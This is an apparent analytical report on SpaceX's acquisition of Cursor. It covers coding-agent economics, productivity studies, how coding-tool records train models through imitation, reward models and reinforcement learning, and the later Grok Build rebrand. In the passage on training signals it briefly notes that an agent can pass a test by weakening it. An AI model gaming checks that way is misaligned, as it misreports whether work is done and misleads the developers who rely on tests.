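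Lorica doubts that other kinds of work will follow coding. When software becomes cheaper, companies may simply build more of it, but an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims. Early figures give his doubt some support. Rijo reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't code spend less than $75 a month on average. But Anthropic says that Cowork spread faster than Claude Code had at the same point after its launch.

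### Revenue without profit

Cursor's revenue is a poor guide to its earnings because the company paid so much for models. Sacra puts Cursor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, at about −20%, which means it was spending about $1.20 to serve each dollar of sales. On sales of $4 billion a year, that margin would produce a loss of about $800 million before the cost of programmers and sales staff.

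TechCrunch reported that the $2 billion Cursor was trying to raise in the spring would not have been enough for it to break even. Since Cursor already had $2.7 billion in the bank, this implies that it planned to spend heavily, presumably in part on training models.

According to IDC, growth alone didn't help Cursor because its costs rise along with sales. Each additional task sends more work to models owned by Anthropic or OpenAI. Cursor built version 2.5 of its own model, Composer, on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, so it doesn't pay a rival each time a customer uses Composer.

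Anthropic's results are better, but they don't show that coding is more profitable than chat. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. The third quarter also included about $2 billion of charges for matching charitable donations, without which Anthropic would have made a profit.

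OpenAI, which has a huge free audience, had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, or about $1.60 for each dollar of sales, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). Anthropic lost even more per dollar of sales in the first half of 2025, about $1.84, based on figures in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), so the chatbot alone may not explain OpenAI's loss. Anthropic's finances improved because sales grew much faster than computing costs, and OpenAI's 2026 accounts may show the same.

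Falling prices are a risk for any business that charges by usage. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with the previous version. Customers would have to run about 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from them as before.

### Are the savings easy to calculate?

Caswell's argument depends on businesses being able to see what they gain, but they hardly need to for a cheap subscription. If a developer costs her employer $75 an hour, a $200 monthly plan pays for itself once it saves her 2.7 hours a month, or less than eight minutes per working day.

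When developers pay by usage instead, Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and $20 per million that it writes. A task that involves reading two million tokens and writing 100,000 costs $10 before discounts. A developer who delegates twenty such tasks a day spends $4,200 a month, and the agent has to save her more than two and a half hours every day to justify the expense. A consultant told Axios that one company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

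Measuring the hours saved is hard. In early 2025 the research group METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, and most of the programmers used Cursor when AI was allowed. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it.

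Today's agents are so much better that the slowdown no longer applies. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured matters more, because many companies judge these tools by asking their developers.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning participants were about 18% faster with AI, while new recruits were about 4% faster. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. The design had also stopped working properly because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably removed the tasks where it helped most. METR concluded that the true gain was likely larger than it had measured.

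Studies of output rather than time give mixed results. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found in 2025 that companies completed 39% more code changes after Cursor made its agent the default. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar ones that didn't. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain faded within a few months, while their code remained more complex. A company that counted only the first month's output would overestimate its return.

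So businesses are paying for coding agents without a reliable measure of how much the agents save. The spending may still be sensible, since developers' refusal to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them. But the revenue is less secure than Caswell suggests, because a finance director who can't verify the savings may cut the budget or switch to a cheaper model.

### Chips and computing power

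AI companies take in more money from data-centre products than from chatbots or coding agents. Nvidia sold about $194 billion of these products in its financial year to January 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had total revenue of $17.7 billion in 2025.

Chip sales can far exceed AI revenue for a time because customers buy chips for several years of use and in expectation of future demand, while a subscription pays for the current month's service. Eventually, the chip buyers need enough paying users to justify what they spent.

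Much of what those users pay already goes to the owners of computing capacity. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 cents of each dollar it took in. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that the company's payments to SpaceX alone could reach $3.1 billion a month if neither side ends the contract early. At that rate, SpaceX would receive about $37 billion a year, nine times Cursor's annualised revenue in June, for renting computers to one of Cursor's main competitors.

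## What has Cursor added to SpaceX's AI business?

SpaceX had chips to rent to Anthropic partly because too few customers were using its own Grok models, and it bought Cursor to attract more. Cursor has since given SpaceX a popular coding product and helped to train two new versions of Grok. But Cursor earns far less than the rented chips, and SpaceX still offers Cursor's users models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

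### What each company lacked

To compete in coding agents, a company needs computing power, good models and a product that developers already use. Tunguz used these three needs to explain the April agreement. In his view, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had all three, while SpaceX had the computing power and Cursor had the product and a promising model, Composer.

SpaceX said its computing capacity was equivalent to a million H100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip until 2024. It planned to lend Cursor tens of thousands of chips to train Composer 2.5, according to a Business Insider report cited by SiliconANGLE. Anthropic's contract implies a price of roughly $3,800 a month per chip, at which 30,000 chips would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Cursor's $2.7 billion in cash would have covered less than two years of that cost, even before salaries. According to IDC, training a large model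 takes thousands of chips running at full load for weeks, which ordinary cloud companies struggle to guarantee.

Cursor was in a hurry because its main suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were also its main competitors. Either company could raise the price of its models or keep the best ones for itself. By late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than Cursor, according to Sacra.

IDC separates a coding agent into a model and a harness, the software around the model that plans the work, opens files and runs tools. Cursor had a good harness but was buying its models from rivals. The model determines how well the agent reasons and accounts for most of the cost.

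Anthropic does not fit Tunguz's argument well. It rents a great deal of computing power, some of it from SpaceX, yet it has outgrown Cursor. A company can evidently do well without owning everything it needs if it can get the rest by contract. Cursor and SpaceX already had such a contract in April.

### How a coding tool's records can train a model

The online shop that charges some customers sales tax twice shows why SpaceX wanted programmers' records as training data. While the developer fixes the fault, a tool like Cursor can record:

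1. her request, and the files the agent opened
2. the agent's first edit, which removes the tax from the basket page
3. her rejection of that edit, because customers should see the tax before they pay
4. the agent's second edit, which removes the tax from the invoice module instead, and which she accepts
5. the test results, which show that the shop now charges the right amount

The simplest way to use this record is to train the model by imitation. Given the request and the files, the model becomes more likely to produce the edit the developer accepted.

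Her rejection is useful as well, because it shows that she preferred one edit to another. Developers of AI models often train a separate scoring model, called a reward model, on many such comparisons. The usual formula turns two scores into a probability:

chance that she prefers edit A to edit B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The chance is 50% if the two edits have equal scores and 88% if A's score is two points higher. Suppose the reward model first gives both tax edits the same score. Since the developer chose the second, training raises that edit's score and lowers the other's. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score edits that no developer has seen.

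Tests let developers train a model without a person judging its work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose it tries to fix the tax fault eight times and passes the tests twice. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average is 0.25. One common method compares each attempt with that average, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes the choices behind the passes more likely and the others less likely.

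If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The tasks therefore have to get harder as the model improves. Cursor creates increasingly difficult artificial tasks, according to ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation*, a summary of a talk by the company. Creating the tasks and grading the attempts takes a lot of computing power on top of the training.

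ZenML also describes a method that uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher version gets a hint, for example that two parts of the shop add the tax, and the student version learns to give the same answer without the hint.

All these signals can mislead. A tired developer may accept a bad edit without reading it, and an agent can pass a test by weakening it. If the shop has no test for invoices, the wrong fix may look as good as the right one.

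The value of Cursor's records to SpaceX is also uncertain. Reinforcement learning on artificial tasks needs a lot of computing power but few customer records. Anthropic and OpenAI can also collect similar records from Claude Code and Codex, so the data is more likely to help SpaceX catch up with them than to put it ahead.

### Whose code can SpaceX use?

Cursor contributed datasets, prompts, workflows, software code and staff to the April partnership, according to Nordqvist. The company later said that Grok 4.5 was trained on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", a Business Insider quotation that appears in *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* (Sunil, 2026). "Cursor data" could mean customers' code, records of agents at work, artificial tasks or all three.

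Cursor's announcements of the partnership and the completed takeover discuss computing power and cheaper models but don't mention customers' code. Before the takeover, Cursor's policy was not to train on the code of anyone who had a setting called Privacy Mode on. With the setting off, Cursor could use a customer's prompts, edits and code to train its models. Privacy Mode was on by default for members of company teams.

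That default limits what SpaceX gained. Businesses probably provided about 65% of Cursor's revenue in June, and if most of them left Privacy Mode on, Cursor's training data came mainly from individuals. Data from a hobbyist's website is of little use for training a model to work on a bank's twenty-year-old payment system, and SpaceX has had trouble winning large companies like banks as customers.

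Rivals' models also wrote many of the edits in Cursor's records, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms forbid customers to train competing models on the output. SpaceX may be free to train on developers' requests and on their rejections of edits, but perhaps not on the edits themselves, which Claude may have written. OpenAI's latest agreement with SpaceX, announced on 2 December, includes stronger protections on the use of its models' output, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was probably worried that SpaceX would use that output to train Grok.

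### From Composer to Grok 4.6

Cursor built Composer by taking an existing open-source model and training it further on software work, as a Cursor researcher explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A model can store only a limited amount in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a fairly small model can be good at programming and cheap to run if it uses all its weights for that work.

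Cursor released three versions of Composer in under six months. Composer 1.5 used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the original. Composer 2 added continued pretraining, in which the model is trained on large amounts of additional material before reinforcement learning. By Cursor's own assessment in April, Composer 2 had reached "frontier-level performance at a fraction of the cost of other models". Cursor also said that each increase in computing power had produced a clearly better model, so it had good reason to want access to Colossus.

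SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5 on 8 July. Moon (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that it was the first Grok that Cursor had helped to train, and the first model Cursor had worked on that was not only for software engineering. The companies wanted it to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*. Musk described Grok 4.5 as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.7, but much faster", comparing it with an older version of Claude than the companies had targeted.

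The Information noted that SpaceX was late, since models for coding and agents were not new by July. But it also saw the release as a sign that SpaceXAI was still trying to build its own AI business rather than only rent out its chips.

Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, two days before the takeover took effect. Cursor (2026) called it "an early look at what we can now build together" and promised customers better models at lower cost. By December, Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5 and OpenAI was selling the GPT-6.2 models, so matching Opus 4.7 would no longer make SpaceX's models as good as either company's.

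The move from Composer to Grok also has a drawback. IDC argued in June that Cursor's great advantage was its exclusive focus on software. Anthropic and OpenAI have to make one model good at many things, and training that improves one skill can harm another. Cursor's researchers now face the same problem, because Grok 4.5 is for general office work as well as coding. Cursor's website still listed Composer beside Grok in August, so the company has not entirely abandoned the specialised approach.

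### Cursor becomes Grok Build

SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November. The company said it had rewritten the program from scratch and made it three to ten times faster. Cursor's team now works inside SpaceXAI, which has started calling itself SpaceXSI, and Truell is the unit's senior vice president of AI software, according to Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*.

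SpaceX already had a coding agent, Grok Build, which ran in the terminal and now uses Cursor's agent framework. Bonifacic (2026) points out in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the renamed editor keeps the harness that made Cursor popular. SpaceX thus replaced its own software with Cursor's and put its brand on it, which is good evidence that the purchase supplied something SpaceX had failed to build.

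Grok Build still offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and open-source developers, though OpenAI's were in doubt for three months. About two weeks after the takeover, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, citing earlier contract disputes with Musk's companies. Developers could still have used its models by opening their own OpenAI accounts and paying standard prices. OpenAI extended the deadline on the day, and the December agreement kept its models in the product, including the whole GPT-6 family.

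The takeover worsened Cursor's position with OpenAI, a supplier that had worked with it for nearly four years. OpenAI gave notice within weeks of SpaceX becoming Cursor's owner. It then changed its mind, perhaps because it earns money whenever a Grok Build user chooses one of its models.

The best available evidence about Grok's quality is that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's GPT models. If most developers were happy with Grok, SpaceX could have let OpenAI leave and saved what it pays for GPT. This evidence isn't conclusive, because SpaceX may have made the agreement to keep a few large customers who insist on GPT.

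Ehsan thinks the new name is a risk because developers liked Cursor partly for its neutrality between models. Truell says the company is "continuing to double down" on model choice, but a product called Grok Build doesn't look neutral. IDC had also warned in June that some businesses hesitate to buy from a company so closely linked to Musk's politics. It thought SpaceX had strong financial reasons to give Cursor a lot of independence but wasn't sure they would be enough. SpaceX absorbed the team and dropped the Cursor name within four months.

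### Have customers and staff stayed?

Cursor brought in $608 million between the takeover on 14 August and 30 September. Over a full year, that rate comes to:

$608 million × 365 ÷ 48 days = $4.6 billion

This is about 15% more than the $4 billion that Sacra estimated for June, so Cursor had not lost customers in large numbers by the end of September. But its growth had slowed sharply since the three months before June, when annualised revenue doubled, according to Sacra. The slowdown could mean that customers were switching to competitors, or that Sacra's June estimate was too high.

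The September figure is also early. OpenAI had given notice only a month before, and a company with an annual contract can't leave at once. The figure doesn't reflect any effect of the new name, which came two months later.

Claude Code is now a much larger business than Cursor. The rough estimate of $34 billion for Anthropic's annualised coding revenue in October is about seven times Cursor's rate, though this slightly overstates the gap because Anthropic's total includes what Cursor pays for Claude. Cursor was ahead of Claude Code until late 2025. Sacra's $1 billion estimate for Codex is from January, which is too old for a fair comparison.

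Cursor's employees have strong financial reasons to stay. SpaceX recorded a purchase price of $42.5 billion and another $23.4 billion in share awards that depend on future work. The 73.5 million unvested units and options that SpaceX took over at closing account for less than half of those awards, since they would be worth at most $10.3 billion at $140 a share. Much of the remaining $13 billion probably consists of shares that the founders and other early employees received at closing but will lose if they leave too soon.

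Awards like these can keep employees at a company for a few years, but they can't make them productive. SpaceX will expense the $23.4 billion as employees earn it, which will reduce the AI division's profits.

### Rent and software in the AI division's accounts

The AI division's revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion. SpaceX credited new cloud contracts, Cursor and wider use of Grok. It divides the third-quarter figure into $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure", according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The larger category combines revenue from chip rentals and software sales.

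A rough separation is possible. In the second quarter, the new cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion, which leaves $0.96 billion for advertising, Grok subscriptions and everything else. If that remainder stayed the same in the third quarter, the division earned:

| Source of revenue | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing capacity rented to others | $1.6 billion | About $6.0 billion (estimate) |
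| Cursor, from 14 August | None | $0.6 billion |
| Advertising, Grok and other | $0.96 billion | $0.96 billion (assumed) |
| Total | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |

The rent estimate is probably a little high because SpaceX says more people used Grok. If the last category grew by half, rent would be about $5.5 billion. Either figure fits the contracts. Anthropic and Google would together pay $6.5 billion a quarter at full rates, but some of the capacity may not have been ready in July.

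Cursor therefore provided about 8% of the division's revenue and 12% of its growth. It will count for more in the fourth quarter, when SpaceX will own it for all three months. At September's rate, it would add another $1.2 billion, bringing its revenue under SpaceX's ownership to about $1.8 billion for the year. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected $2.5 billion in 2026 and $13 billion in 2027, according to Sunil. To reach $2.5 billion, Cursor would need to bring in $1.9 billion in the fourth quarter, an annual rate of about $7.5 billion.

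The AI division's profitability has improved even faster than its sales. In 2025 it lost about $2 for every dollar of revenue, according to figures Tunguz took from the prospectus. Its operating loss was $1.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, Gerut reports, SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, including $2.37 billion from its Connectivity segment, which leaves $0.42 billion for AI and rockets combined.

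The rocket business apparently lost about $0.6 billion in the second quarter, since Connectivity earned $1.7 billion and the whole company lost $0.14 billion. If the rocket business lost a similar amount in the third quarter, the AI division made a profit of about $1 billion.

The profit came from renting out data centres. Cursor can hardly have caused that change. If its gross margin was still −20%, it lost about $120 million on $608 million of sales, before paying its programmers and sales staff.

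Better Grok models could improve Cursor's gross margin. Suppose each dollar of Cursor's sales costs $1.20 to serve, all of it paid to rivals for their models. If half the work moved to a Grok model that costs a quarter as much, Cursor would spend 60 cents on rivals' models and 15 cents on Grok. The total would fall to 75 cents, turning a 20% gross loss into a 25% gross profit.

But when SpaceX uses one of its own chips to run Grok for a programmer, it gives up the $3,800 a month it could get by renting that chip to Anthropic. Moving work to Grok pays only if it saves more than the lost rent, at least while customers are queuing for capacity.

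Cursor could still become important if Anthropic stops renting SpaceX's chips. Anthropic's contract runs until May 2029, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. If that happened, SpaceX would have hundreds of thousands of idle chips, and Grok Build would be one of the few products it owns that could use them.

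### Is buying companies a good way to catch up?

Buying Cursor quickly gave SpaceX a product that developers already used. Cursor was already earning billions of dollars a year, and SpaceX could hardly have built such a business itself in the eight months since April. Few of Cursor's customers came because of SpaceX, though, and they could still leave.

The case that buying Cursor helped SpaceX is weaker for models. Cursor helped train Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 while it was still a separate company working under the April contract, so SpaceX did not need to own Cursor to get them. But a partnership with no expected acquisition might have produced less, because Cursor would have been foolish to give trillions of tokens of its data to a competitor it didn't expect to join.

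SpaceX had already tried to enter AI through an acquisition when it bought xAI in February. xAI's data centres now bring in most of the AI division's revenue, but Grok attracted so few businesses that SpaceX also bought Cursor. The two purchases quickly gave SpaceX working assets, but not a model that developers clearly prefer to Claude or GPT.

SpaceX can't easily buy a leading AI developer either. Investors have valued Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $800 billion each, and OpenAI is unlikely to sell itself to Elon Musk, who spent the past year fighting it in court. SpaceX could buy smaller companies for their researchers or data, but it would still have to train its own model. Its chips and its ability to keep Cursor's researchers therefore matter more to catching up than another acquisition would.
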